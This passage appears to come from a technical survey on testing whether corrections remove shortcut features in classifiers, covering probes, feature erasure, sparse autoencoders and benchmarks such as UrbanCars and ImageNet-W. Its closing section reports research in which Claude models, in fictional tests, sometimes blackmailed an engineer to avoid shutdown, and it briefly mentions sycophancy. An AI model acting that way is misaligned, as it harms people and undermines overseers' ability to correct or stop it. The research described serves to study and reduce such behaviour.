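The probes have almost the same accuracy on real tags, but the large one could have reached nearly that accuracy on random tags. Measuring selectivity can also change how layers compare. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

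The method assumes that a probe can solve the control task only by memorizing it. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that this makes the control unlike real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control gives it the same tag everywhere, so a probe does best by ignoring context. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a new kind of probe scored 74.5% on random tags, so it looked like the least selective probe, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures how many bits are needed to transmit the labels to someone who has the activations. A feature that a probe learns from a few examples needs fewer bits than one that takes thousands, even if the final accuracy is the same.

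On Waterbirds, a control task could assign each bird species a random "water" or "land" label. This control would help establish whether the network encodes the background, but not whether the network uses it.

### Removing the feature and watching the output

Testing whether the model uses a feature requires an intervention. In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues removed a property from a model's activations and measured how much its performance on its ordinary task fell. They trained a linear probe for the property, deleted the directions it used, trained another probe on what was left, and repeated this until no linear probe did better than guessing the most common label. This procedure is called iterative nullspace projection (INLP). As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions, since any large deletion is likely to hurt performance.

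They applied this to the last layer of BERT, which predicted 94% of words correctly when it could see them:

| Property removed | Directions deleted | Probe accuracy before | Word accuracy after | After deleting random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 738 | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech (12 types) | 264 | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places etc. | 133 | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
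| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

A probe identified the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, well above the 59% from always guessing the more common answer, but removing that information did not hurt the model's performance. Part of speech clearly mattered. Elazar and colleagues conclude that grammatical relations mattered too, but the evidence for this is much weaker. Removing them lowered BERT's accuracy by 87 points, but deleting as many random directions lowered it by 82, because BERT's layer has only 768 directions and the procedure deleted nearly all of them.

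As a further control, the researchers attached the correct label for the deleted property to the stripped activations and retrained the output step. Accuracy recovered fully for part of speech but only to 73.8% for grammatical relations, so deleting grammatical relations had removed other information too.

The phrase result also has limits. When BERT predicted hidden words, as it was trained to do, removing information about where phrases start lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, slightly more than deleting random directions did. Elazar and colleagues suggest that the model may also use phrase boundaries in earlier layers, so finding that one layer's output no longer depends on a feature doesn't show that the rest of the network ignores it.

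When a concept is correlated with the task label, amnesic probing can suggest that a classifier uses the concept when it doesn't. Kumar and colleagues trained text classifiers on examples with only one value of a concept, such as sentence pairs that all lacked negation, so that the classifiers had no reason to use it. They then ran INLP on data in which the concept was correlated with the task label. At every level of correlation they tried on MNLI, accuracy fell to chance. A researcher using amnesic probing would have concluded that these classifiers depended on negation.

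Stopping the removal early can make a classifier rely more on the concept. In a synthetic task, the concept was sentence length, which matched the label in 80% of examples. By the time accuracy began to drop, changing the length shifted the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 points, more than before the removal started. Kumar and colleagues recommend applying the removal to a model known not to use the feature, and distrusting the method if the model changes. Any study of a correction could use the same sanity check.

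### Erasing a feature in one step

INLP deletes so much because it removes whatever each successive probe happens to use. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, derived the smallest change that hides a feature from every linear probe. They proved that linear probes can do no better than a constant guess exactly when the average activation is the same for every value of the feature. For the usual convex losses, a linear probe's average loss can't be lower than the loss it would have if each activation vector were replaced by the average for its feature value. If those averages are equal, that leaves only a constant guess. The eraser is

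r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ),

where μ is the average activation. W rescales the activations so that all directions have equal variance and are uncorrelated. P then picks out the part that varies with the feature, W⁺ undoes the rescaling, and the formula subtracts the result from x. For a feature with two values, such as water and land, P covers a single direction.

Belrose and colleagues repeated the part-of-speech experiment on BERT. With LEACE, they removed 17 dimensions and found the largest effect in layer 11, whereas INLP had removed 360 and put the largest effect in layer 6. They also erased part of speech from every layer of larger language models. In LLaMA 7B, this raised the prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing random directions left it at 0.69. An older method raised it to 3.24, which would have greatly overstated the model's dependence on part of speech.

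LEACE does not guarantee that a nonlinear probe will fail to recover the feature, and a deep network's later layers are also nonlinear. Even a small edit can harm the model. Ravuru and Srivastava found that BERT's MNLI score fell by about 15 points when they used LEACE to erase their confirmed shortcuts.

### Erasure when the background goes with the bird

The two-weight model shows how correlation can mislead even a precise eraser. Let the activations be c for the bird and s for the background, with equal numbers of waterbirds and landbirds and a 95% match between bird and background. The correlation between c and s is then 0.9, and LEACE turns (c, s) into (c − 0.9s, 0). The original weights were 1 on the bird and 2 on the background, so the model's output becomes:

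| Image | Probability of "waterbird" before | What remains after LEACE | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 0.95 | 0.1 | 0.52 |
| Waterbird on land | 0.27 | 1.9 | 0.87 |
| Landbird on water | 0.73 | −1.9 | 0.13 |
| Landbird on land | 0.05 | −0.1 | 0.48 |

The remaining number averages zero for both backgrounds, so a linear probe on the whole dataset can do no better than chance. But among waterbirds alone, the number is 0.1 on water and 1.9 on land, so a probe can identify the background perfectly. The model's response to the background is now reversed, and it gives waterbirds a higher probability on land than on water. A little noise would also mix up the two common groups, whose values are 0.1 and −0.1. If the eraser had been fitted on balanced groups, it would have left (c, 0), and waterbirds would get a probability of 0.73 on either background.

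This is a case of a general conflict, as He, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*. When a binary feature is associated with a binary task label, no transformation can hide the feature from linear probes both overall and within each class without also removing everything a linear classifier could use for the task. The paper is about the privacy of shared medical images, but the result applies equally to shortcuts. The researchers ran LEACE on 85 pairs of CelebA attributes with four image models, and probes could still detect the erased attribute within classes in all four. They also tried to erase chest tubes from the features of chest X-rays used to detect a collapsed lung. After LEACE, a probe on all patients detected the tubes less well than the diagnosis alone would have, but tubes were still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis.

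A probe that scores at chance after LEACE is weak evidence. On the data used to fit the eraser it is no evidence, because LEACE's formula guarantees that result. A better test is to probe for the background within each class. He and colleagues propose a variant that removes only the differences within classes, and on the X-rays it recovered most of the accuracy lost with LEACE. After this variant is applied, a probe on the skewed data as a whole would still beat chance, because the bird predicts the background.

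### What probes find after a correction

If corrections worked by deleting the shortcut, probes should do worse at detecting it in corrected models. Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, found that probes mostly did better. They corrected BERT with product of experts and similar methods, which use a weak model to steer the main one away from the shortcut. One of these methods, debiased focal loss, gives less weight to examples that the weak model confidently gets right.

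In one of their tests, the shortcut was a second sentence whose words all appear in the first, in the same order. The probe's score is a compression ratio, the number of bits needed to transmit the labels without the activations divided by the number needed with them. A higher ratio means that the shortcut is easier to read. Accuracy is for HANS pairs where the shortcut gives the wrong answer:

| BERT model | Compression | Accuracy on HANS pairs |
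|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 1.4 | – |
| Pretrained only | 1.9 | – |
| Standard training on MNLI | 3.2 | 6.5% |
| Product of experts, shortcut features supplied | 4.2 | 17.4% |
| Debiased focal loss, small weak model | 4.7 | 57.6% |

The probe could extract the shortcut most easily from the model that best resisted it. Strengthening the focal loss raised compression further, which is good evidence that the correction caused the change. Results from nine probes for ordinary linguistic properties, such as tense, changed little, so the corrected models had not simply learned richer representations of everything.

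The pattern has exceptions. On SNLI, two corrected models had lower compression than the standard one and still did better on HANS. Across methods, gains in robustness were associated with easier probing in six of seven comparisons, but each comparison covered only six to eight models, and none of the correlations would be significant at the 5% level on its own. A plausible explanation for the main result is that a model has to detect overlapping sentences to treat them more cautiously. Mendelson and Belinkov say the increase isn't necessarily bad.

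For images, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, asked whether correction improves what the network encodes about the bird. They took networks from standard training and from group DRO, then retrained the last layer of each with DFR. Worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds were:

| Training | As trained | After retraining the last layer |
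|---|---|---|
| Standard | 68.8% | 91.1% |
| Group DRO | 90.6% | 90.0% |

Group DRO's 22-point advantage disappeared. On every dataset tested, correction methods led standard training by at most one or two points once both had a retrained last layer. So group DRO mainly changed how the last layer weighted existing features. The same probably holds for description-based corrections that feed inferred groups into group DRO.

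Waterbirds is a poor benchmark for studying what training adds to a network. A network pretrained only on ImageNet reached 88.2% when just its last layer was fitted, compared with 92.9% after training on Waterbirds. That training also didn't consistently make the background easier or harder to read from the network. On CelebA, gender became harder to read from many networks after training, so a shortcut feature can fade somewhat even when nobody tries to remove it.

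These studies mostly probed the end of the network, where a correction may have had little effect. Tsoy and Konstantinov found that earlier blocks of layers usually contribute more to encoding a spurious feature and later blocks more to forgetting the core feature. They also found that the location of the encoding varied with the dataset and architecture, so it makes sense to probe several layers.

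### Switching off named features

Much recent work uses sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of many learned directions, only a few of which are active on any input. People or language models can name a direction, such as "water", and test it by subtracting that direction from the activations.

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) compared the features a probe reads with the features that affect a model's answers. They told the language model Gemma-2-9B to answer true-or-false questions incorrectly. They ranked 16,384 SAE features by how closely each matched the direction of an existing truth probe, and separately by how sensitive the model's answer was to each feature. The top 16 features in each ranking had only 2 in common.

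Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13.0% of answers, compared with 6.1% for 16 that ranked high only for the probe and 1.0% for 16 random ones. The model still answered "true" or "false" every time, so the flips didn't come from a general breakdown. Removing the probe-only features did, however, shift the probe's own reading about five times as much as removing the shared ones.

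The shared features had an advantage because the researchers selected them partly for their influence on the answers they then measured. When they chose features on half of the questions and tested on the other half, the gap narrowed to 12.2% against 8.5%. The random control is also easy to beat, because most SAE features are inactive on any given input and subtracting an inactive feature does nothing. A fairer control would use random features that are active as often and as strongly as the shared ones.

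A probe can also miss a feature that the model uses if the feature is active only rarely. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) examined 548 cases in which switching off a feature noticeably affected a language model. In 213 of them, the feature was never active at the last word of the text, which was the only position probed.

If suppressing one feature has little effect, that doesn't prove the model ignores what the feature represents. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), suppressing any one of eight selected features in an aircraft classifier changed its predictions far less than blurring the image did, possibly because the network spreads the same information over several features. The features found also depend on the random seed used to train the autoencoder, as *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data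 Learn Different Features* (2025) shows. This doesn't necessarily change the conclusion. In *SALVE* (2025), ten autoencoders learned different features, but suppressing the main feature of one class had nearly the same effect in all ten.

None of these experiments compares a classifier before and after a language-guided correction. To do so, a researcher could switch off all the features that describe the background in both models, then repeat the test with equally active random features. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) reports that suppressing a discovered concept direction substantially raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and CelebA. If a correction has already ended the model's reliance on the shortcut, suppressing that direction should not raise this accuracy further. The comparison is simplest for DFR, which leaves the activations unchanged, so one SAE fits both models. A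 correction that retrains the whole network may need a new SAE, which would make the features harder to match between models.

### Does an unused feature count as removed?

Suppose a corrected classifier no longer responds to the background in any counterfactual test, but a probe can still identify the background from its internal features with 90% accuracy. One view is that the shortcut is gone, because a shortcut is a way of making decisions and the model's decisions no longer depend on the background. A test that required erasure would also fail models that never relied on the background, since ordinary pretraining teaches networks to encode scenery. Erasure could also do harm, because other decisions may need the information. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) takes this position for language models, arguing that the aim should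 be to stop fine-tuning from creating new reliance on a factor, not to delete the factor.

The opposing view is that the model could reuse information it currently ignores. Counterfactual tests cover only the inputs someone thought to try, and further training may make the model rely on the background again. Several results make this a reasonable worry. In one, Izmailov and colleagues let group DRO run to the end of training, and most of the models lost much of their worst-group accuracy, although retraining the last layer restored it. They suggest that the networks had begun to weight the spurious feature more heavily again. Another possible cause is that the models memorized the rare groups.

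Belrose and colleagues come closer to a direct test. They trained a classifier to predict people's professions from BERT's activations on short biographies, then measured the gap in how well it recognized men and women in the same profession. Erasing gender with LEACE lowered this gap from 0.198 to 0.084. Refitting the classifier on the erased activations raised the gap to 0.158, undoing about two-thirds of the improvement, while increasing accuracy by less than one point. So bias can return even after linear erasure, perhaps through the differences within classes that LEACE leaves behind. However, the gap doesn't measure only reliance on gender, because men's and women's biographies can differ in other ways.

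Fine-tuning can create reliance on a shortcut. In *Shortcuts in the Tail*, Sun and Troitskii (2026) took the change that fine-tuning made to a language model's weights, split it into components ordered by size, and dropped the smallest. On CivilComments, this shrank the accuracy gap between groups by up to a factor of five and lowered accuracy by less than two points. Dropping random components didn't work as well, so the improvement depended on which components were dropped. This suggests that the response to the shortcut lay in a part of the update that the task hardly needed, and that a later round of fine-tuning could add such a part again.

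Nobody seems to have fine-tuned a corrected classifier and tracked whether its reliance on the background returns. The experiment would need at least three models: the corrected one, the original, and one that never relied on the background, such as a network trained from the same pretrained weights on balanced groups. All three would get the same further training, first on new birds whose backgrounds carry no information and then on birds whose backgrounds match 70%, 80% or 95% of the time. The experimenter would measure R on fixed counterfactual pairs every hundred updates.

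If reliance on the background returned even when the background was uninformative, the correction would have been superficial. If it returned only on skewed data, and no faster than in the model that never relied on the background, the cause would be the new data rather than a remnant of the old shortcut. A faster return would mean the correction had left a remnant that behavioural tests missed. This would matter a lot to anyone planning to fine-tune the model again, but very little if the model is deployed with frozen weights.

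## Failure groups that the description did not name

Counterfactual pairs and probes both test only the named feature, so they cannot show what a correction did to the rest of the model. A classifier that no longer uses the background may have started using another feature that nobody described. One way to check is to compare accuracy before and after the correction on other failure slices, which are coherent groups of inputs on which the model does much worse than average.

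If the correction removed the named shortcut, accuracy should rise on slices where that feature misleads the model and change little elsewhere. If it only made the model more robust in general, accuracy should rise on many slices, including some unrelated to the description. A gain on the named slice together with a loss on another suggests that the model now relies on a different shortcut. A single average can hide such losses, as with the trade-off Ravuru and Srivastava found between toxic and non-toxic comments.

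Some loss of accuracy is normal even when a correction works perfectly. A blurry gull is easier to recognize against the sea, so a model that stops relying on the background will lose some accuracy on waterbirds over water. This loss occurs on images where the feature named in the description agrees with the label, whereas a model that has switched to another shortcut will lose accuracy on images where that other feature is misleading.

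### Two shortcuts in one dataset

Waterbirds has only one planted shortcut, so it is poorly suited to testing whether a corrected model switches to another. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) introduced UrbanCars, a dataset with two planted shortcuts. Each image shows a car pasted onto a background, with a second object to its right. The task is to tell urban cars, such as sedans and hatchbacks, from country cars, such as pickups and vans. Urban cars usually appear in places like alleys, beside objects like fire hydrants and stop signs. Country cars usually appear on forest or field roads, beside cows, horses or sheep.

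In the training set, the background and the object each match the car 95% of the time, independently of each other. Both match in 90.25% of images, only the background fails to match in 4.75%, only the object fails to match in another 4.75%, and neither matches in 0.25%, or 20 of the 8,000 images. The two classes are equal in size, so class imbalance can't explain any of the results.

Li and colleagues first compute in-distribution accuracy, which weights each group by its share of the training set. Three gaps then compare it with accuracy on images where only the background is unusual, where only the object is unusual, and where both are. They trained a ResNet-50 by several methods, giving some of them labels for both shortcuts and others labels for only one. The table gives averages over six runs:

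| Method and labelled shortcut | In-distribution accuracy | Background gap | Object gap | Gap for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 97.6% | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| Group DRO, both | 91.6% | −10.9 | −3.6 | −16.4 |
| Group DRO, background | 96.0% | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 |
| Group DRO, object | 95.7% | −31.4 | −0.5 | −54.9 |
| Group subsampling, both | 71.1% | −4.7 | −0.3 | −6.3 |
| Group subsampling, background | 92.6% | +1.3 | −36.4 | −35.8 |
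| Group subsampling, object | 93.1% | −60.2 | +2.5 | −62.4 |
| DFR, both | 89.7% | −10.7 | −6.9 | −45.2 |
| DFR, background | 97.4% | −9.8 | −13.6 | −58.9 |
| DFR, object | 97.4% | −19.1 | −8.6 | −64.9 |

A language-guided correction that names only the background is comparable to the table rows with only background labels. In each of those rows, the background gap shrank and the object gap grew. Labelling both shortcuts avoided this, but accuracy fell to 71.1%, probably because subsampling to the smallest of eight groups leaves 10 images per group, or 80 in total. DFR reduced the gap for the labelled shortcut less than subsampling did, but it also widened the other gap much less. Li and colleagues call DFR the more conservative choice when some shortcuts are unknown.

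*Peel, Don't Whack (2026)* gives the theory for corrections that edit images. A model that is invariant to a family of edits covering every shortcut can depend only on the core features. This is not guaranteed if the edits cover only some of the shortcuts.

### Did the model really rely more on the other shortcut?

Li and colleagues compare these results to Whac-A-Mole, because suppressing one shortcut amplifies another. The gaps they report somewhat overstate the amplification, because the object gap covers only images with the usual background. On those images, a model that uses both cues can rely on the background when the object is misleading. Once the correction stops the model from using the background, the same reliance on the object causes more errors.

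The published gaps are enough to work out accuracy in all four kinds of image:

| Training | Both usual | Only background unusual | Only object unusual | Both unusual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99.2% | 82.3% | 86.4% | 28.4% |
| Subsampling, background labels | 94.5% | 93.9% | 56.2% | 56.8% |
| Subsampling, object labels | 96.3% | 32.9% | 95.6% | 30.7% |

Under standard training, an unusual object lowers accuracy by 13 points on the usual background and 54 on an unusual one, or 33 on average. After subsampling with background labels, it lowers accuracy by about 38 points on either background. The object gap therefore tripled, while the average effect of the object rose by only about five points. Subsampling with object labels did amplify the other shortcut by this measure, since the average drop from an unusual background rose from 37 points to 64. Another method, which fits a separate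 last layer for each background label, widened the object gap from 11.2 to 27.0 while the average effect of the object fell to 28 points. A wider gap on an undescribed slice can therefore mean that the model relies more on another shortcut, or only that it has lost a cue that used to keep its predictions correct when the other shortcut misled it. Testing the second feature at both values of the first distinguishes these two explanations.

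Someone who grouped the same test images only by car and background would have thought subsampling succeeded. Subsampling with background labels raised accuracy on unusual backgrounds from 55% to 75% and lowered it on usual backgrounds from 93% to 75%, so the background no longer made a difference. Without object labels, the 18-point loss would look like the normal result of giving up a helpful cue.

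### Generic methods and early diagnoses

Methods with no information about the shortcuts had uneven effects on UrbanCars too. Mixup, which blends pairs of images along with their labels, shrank all three gaps slightly, to 12.6, 9.3 and 61.8 points, as one would expect from generic robustness. CutMix shrank the object gap to 4.8 points but widened the background gap to 45.0. It also lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 73.9% to 47.4%. Li and colleagues attribute this to CutMix labeling its composite images in proportion to the area each source image fills. The background usually fills more of an image than the object does, so the network learns to rely more on the background. Since a generic method can also cause a loss on an undescribed slice, such a loss does not prove that a correction was targeted.

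A diagnosis can also depend on how long the model has trained. After one pass through the training data, the standard model's predictions on balanced images agreed with the background 82.6% of the time and with the object 60.6%. After two passes, both figures were about 71%. Just Train Twice (JTT) trains a first model briefly and then gives its mistakes more weight. With a first model trained for one pass, JTT reduced the background gap to 8.1 points and raised the object gap to 13.3. With two passes, the background gap was 23.3 and the object gap 5.3. A person or language model describing the first model's mistakes might well have blamed the background after one pass and mentioned the objects more after two.

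At least one of the differences that Li and colleagues count as amplification is too small to deserve the name. An augmentation method that replaces the car's surroundings with noise almost eliminated the object gap, while the background gap rose from 15.3 to 16.0 points, a change of less than one image in the 125 behind that figure. Their own method, Last Layer Ensemble, trains a separate last layer on each kind of edited image and learns which layer to rely on for a given input. It cut the gaps to 2.1, 2.7 and 5.9 points, but someone has to name both shortcuts first, and Li and colleagues warn that it may amplify any unnamed shortcut.

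### The watermark on ImageNet's cartons

UrbanCars is artificial, so Li and colleagues also looked for a natural shortcut in ImageNet. Many training images of cartons have a pale watermark in Chinese characters, apparently because the images came from carton sellers' websites. No carton image in the validation set has one. They added a similar watermark to every validation image to make a test set called ImageNet-W. They measured how much accuracy fell over all 1,000 classes and how much it rose on cartons, and they call the rise the carton gap. A model that ignored the watermark would score zero on both measures.

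The networks below are all ResNet-50s trained from start to finish. Cutout hides part of each image, AugMix mixes several distorted copies of it, and style transfer trains on stylized images, a method earlier work used to raise shape bias.

| Training | Accuracy without watermark | Drop with watermark | Rise in "carton" probability, all images | Carton gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.1% | 26.7 | 7.6 | +40 |
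| Mixup | 76.1% | 18.6 | 3.4 | +38 |
| Cutout | 77.0% | 18.0 | 2.9 | +32 |
| AugMix | 77.5% | 16.8 | 2.6 | +36 |
| CutMix | 78.5% | 14.8 | 1.9 | +22 |
| Style transfer | 60.1% | 17.3 | 4.9 | +52 |

CutMix uses no information about watermarks, yet it cut the drop from 26.7 to 14.8 points and almost halved the carton gap. The same figures from a correction that named the watermark would have looked like good evidence for the description. The exact size of the effect is uncertain, because an appendix to the same paper gives a drop of 19.5 points for CutMix and 12.3 for Mixup. In both sets of figures, all four generic methods reduced the drop by at least seven points.

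Much of the drop may not come from the carton shortcut. The standard network's average probability for "carton" rose by only 7.6 points, so many of the new errors were probably predictions of other wrong classes. A watermark across the middle of an image also hides part of the object, and training on images with patches pasted over them would help with that. Tests with other text give an idea of the size of this effect. Writing "shortcut" in English across the images lowered the standard network's accuracy by 6.4 points, and six simpler Chinese characters lowered it by 6.1. Neither is a perfect control edit, because both also raised accuracy on cartons.

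In another set of experiments, Li and colleagues retrained only the last layer and added a correction aimed at the watermark, which laid random characters of random size and position over the training images. The last two columns give the drop on stylized images, where texture misleads, and the drop when an object's background comes from a random class instead of its own:

| Last layer retrained with | Accuracy | Watermark drop | Carton gap | Texture drop | Background drop |
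|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 76.4% | 25.4 | +30 | 69.4 | 5.2 |
| CutMix | 75.9% | 25.8 | +32 | 69.3 | 5.7 |
| Random watermarks | 76.3% | 5.8 | +14 | 69.3 | 5.3 |
| Stylized images | 75.9% | 25.9 | +36 | 64.0 | 5.7 |
| Swapped backgrounds | 76.0% | 25.0 | +36 | 68.4 | 4.7 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 76.3% | 6.2 | +10 | 61.0 | 3.8 |

The results in the random watermarks row are close to what a targeted correction should produce. The watermark drop shrank by almost 20 points, while ordinary accuracy and the other two drops barely changed. CutMix no longer helped, so its earlier benefit must have come from changes deeper in the network. A generic control should therefore retrain the same layers as the correction. However, the test watermark resembles the training ones, so part of the improvement may be specific to similar text.

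Stylized images and swapped backgrounds both raised the carton gap from 30 to 36 points. Li and colleagues plausibly attribute this to the watermark, which both edits leave visible and restyling sometimes makes more prominent. But ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, so the six-point increase corresponds to just three carton images.

### Gaps that shrink because accuracy fell

The style transfer network trained from start to finish seems to have improved on one measure and worsened on the other. Its drop with the watermark was 17.3 points instead of 26.7, but its carton gap was 52 points instead of 40. Its accuracy without the watermark was also much lower, at 60.1%, which affects both measures.

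A model with lower starting accuracy has fewer correct answers to lose, so its accuracy can drop by fewer points when the watermark appears. The standard network lost 35% of its correct answers (26.7 points out of 76.1), and the style transfer network lost 29%. If the style transfer network had also lost 35%, its accuracy would have dropped by 21.1 points. So more than half of its 9.4-point advantage comes from its lower starting accuracy. With the watermark present, it was still less accurate than the standard network, at 42.8% against 49.4%. CutMix lost only 19% of its correct answers, or 25% by the appendix's figure, and it had the highest starting accuracy in the table, so low accuracy can't explain its result.

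The carton gap has the opposite problem, because a model with low accuracy on cartons has more room to rise. The standard network starts at 48% on cartons, so its gap cannot exceed 52 points. The comparison is also fragile. Li and colleagues repeated it on a newer collection with only ten cartons, where the gap was 70 points for standard training and 40 for style transfer. Over all 60 cartons, the watermark added 27 correct answers for the standard network and 30 for the style-transfer network. That difference is too small to show that style transfer increased reliance on the watermark.

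As with the skin-lesion patches, scoring only images that both models get right without the added cue removes most of this distortion, though it leaves out the harder images. Reporting the raw accuracies next to every gap takes no extra work and lets readers do the division themselves.

### Subtracting the gain that higher accuracy would bring

A model that gets better in general will usually get better on hard slices too, and one can estimate how much of a slice's gain this explains. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 ImageNet models on their usual test set and on several others. Among the 78 models with ordinary training, accuracy on the usual test set predicted accuracy on a newly collected one almost perfectly. They therefore define effective robustness as the accuracy that this trend leaves unexplained:

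ρ = acc₂ − β(acc₁),

where acc₁ is accuracy on the usual test set, acc₂ is accuracy on the shifted one, and β is the trend. To fit β, they convert both accuracies p to log(p / (1 − p)) and draw a straight line through the ordinary models. They also report relative robustness, τ, which is the plain change in acc₂ after an intervention.

In their example, one model scores 80% and 75% on the two test sets, and another scores 90% and 76%. The second model is more accurate on both, but its accuracy falls by 14 percentage points under the shift, compared with 5 for the first.

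The method also works for failure slices if one fits a separate trend for each. Suppose ordinary models with 80% overall accuracy score 50% on some slice, and those with 90% score 70%. A correction raises overall accuracy from 80% to 85% and accuracy on the slice from 50% to 68%. At 85% overall, the trend predicts 59% on the slice, so any equally large improvement in overall accuracy would have brought 9 of the 18 points gained there. A targeted correction should have a clearly positive ρ on the named slice and a ρ near zero on the others.

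More data of the same kind moves a model along the trend, so a positive ρ helps rule out the simplest rival explanation, that the model improved only because it saw more such data. When Taori and colleagues cut the ImageNet training set by factors of up to 32, accuracy fell but effective robustness did not change. Some models trained on much larger outside datasets rose one or two points above the trend, and others did not. Data from a new source, such as an image generator, could therefore produce a positive ρ even if the description contributed nothing, so a matched control is still necessary.

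A positive ρ doesn't guarantee a better model, so a useful correction needs a positive τ as well. On pairs of similar video frames, adversarially trained networks had an average ρ of 6.7 points and an average τ of −8.5. They were more robust than their low accuracy would suggest, but less accurate on the hard frames than ordinary networks.

On shortcut datasets, acc₁ should be measured on balanced images outside the slice. Using the shortcut raises accuracy on data like the training set, so a successful correction may lower that accuracy, as background subsampling did on UrbanCars. If acc₁ were measured on such data, the trend would then predict a low score on every slice, and the correction would look good on all of them. The trend also needs enough baseline models, preferably of the same architecture, and it may not be a straight line.

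### When gains elsewhere are a good sign

An undescribed slice may improve because it shares the named feature, rather than because the model became more robust in general. If the description attributes errors on waterbirds to water backgrounds, the correction should also improve accuracy on landbirds over water, even if the description never mentions them. In a classifier with many classes, boats on trailers or ducks on lawns might improve for the same reason. Evaluators should group such slices with the named one before looking at the results.

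A correction that removes a shortcut should help more in slices where the shortcut is more strongly associated with the label. If it helps classes with a weak association just as much, shortcut removal is a less likely explanation for the gain. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging (2026)* varied how strongly a shortcut was associated with the label in training. On altered handwritten digits, correction methods brought no substantial gain until the association passed 85%, and most gained about 5 to 10 points of AUROC at 95%. The pattern was less regular on chest X-rays.

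A correction might also teach a broader rule than the description states. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee et al., 2025) tested this on models that answer questions about images. From 11,225 questions that GPT-4o got wrong, GPT-4o and human reviewers picked those where a misleading cue seemed responsible, such as an umbrella that suggests rain on a sunny day. An image generator then made ten pictures with each cue and ten without. The researchers kept the 124 cues that lowered accuracy by at least 30 points in one of three models.

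They fine-tuned two models on some of the cues and tested them on others. One control used ordinary questions from the same sources. The table gives accuracy on the real questions with unseen cues, then on ordinary questions:

| Fine-tuning data | Llama, unseen cues | Llama, ordinary | Qwen, unseen cues | Qwen, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.6% | 73.4% | 35.2% | 81.2% |
| Ordinary questions | 48.8% | 71.2% | 34.4% | 79.8% |
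| Real questions with other cues | 59.2% | 66.5% | 45.6% | 81.4% |
| Generated images with other cues | 80.0% | 56.8% | 78.4% | 67.2% |
| Generated images and ordinary questions | 71.2% | 64.7% | 64.8% | 74.5% |

Ordinary fine-tuning accounts for 7 of the 38 points that Llama gained from the generated images, and for none of Qwen's gain. Training on misleading cues therefore also helped the models with cues they had not trained on. Yang and colleagues suggest that the models learned to attend to the whole scene, and that accuracy on ordinary questions fell because the models had relied on shortcuts to answer them.

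The fine-tuned models could instead have learned to reject the most obvious answer, because every training question had a tempting wrong answer. Every test question with a cue had one too, so this strategy would raise scores on those questions, though it would lower them on ordinary ones. Random guessing scores 40.7% on the questions with a cue. If each has either two or four options, about 63% have two, and a model that rejected the tempting option and guessed among the rest would score about 75%. The models can't have applied this rule everywhere, or they would have scored far below 57% and 67% on ordinary questions. Testing them on pictures in which the cue points to the right answer, such as an umbrella in the rain, would help show whether they learned this rule.

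A generic warning that named no cue also helped. When Yang and colleagues told GPT-4o to describe possible misleading features before answering, and not to rely on them, its accuracy on the real questions rose from 16.1% to 41.9%. When they asked only for step-by-step reasoning, accuracy was 25.0%. A generic warning is therefore a sensible control for any correction that works through a prompt.

Naming the failure in a prompt can backfire. *Beacon (2025)* tested instructions against sycophancy, a language model's tendency to agree with its user at the expense of accuracy. Llama 3.1 8B made most of its errors on questions with an emotional framing, so its instructions warned against that. Accuracy fell from 88.0% to 78.7%, and a new type of error related to tone appeared. *Beacon* calls this a whack-a-mole effect, but the named failure also rose from 7.5% to 14.7% of all answers. Its share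 of the errors rose only from 62.5% to 68.75%, which would hide most of that increase if reported alone.

### Training on the test and passing a separate audit

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) shows the difference between a narrow fix and a broader one especially clearly. It studies a language model's behaviour rather than a classifier's shortcut, but the evaluation problem is the same. In fictional tests, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes took harmful actions, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers generated thousands of similar dilemmas and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on responses in which the model chose not to take the harmful action.

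This lowered the rate of misbehaviour on the test from 22% to 15%. Training on responses that also explained the ethical reasons lowered it to about 3%, and a larger set of these responses lowered it to about 1%. But training on cases so similar to the test did not reduce misbehaviour in a separate automated audit of a wider range of situations. Anyone who looked only at the original test would have thought the problem was almost solved.

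The alternative was a set of conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. With about 3 million tokens, it did as well on the test as the other approach did with 85 million, and it gave the best overall result on the audit. The quality of the responses mattered at least as much as the distance between the training data and the test. When Kutasov and colleagues left out the step in which Claude rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's statement of its values, the rate on the test went back up to 19%. They also point out that training on the kind of case a test uses makes the test less able to detect any problem that remains.

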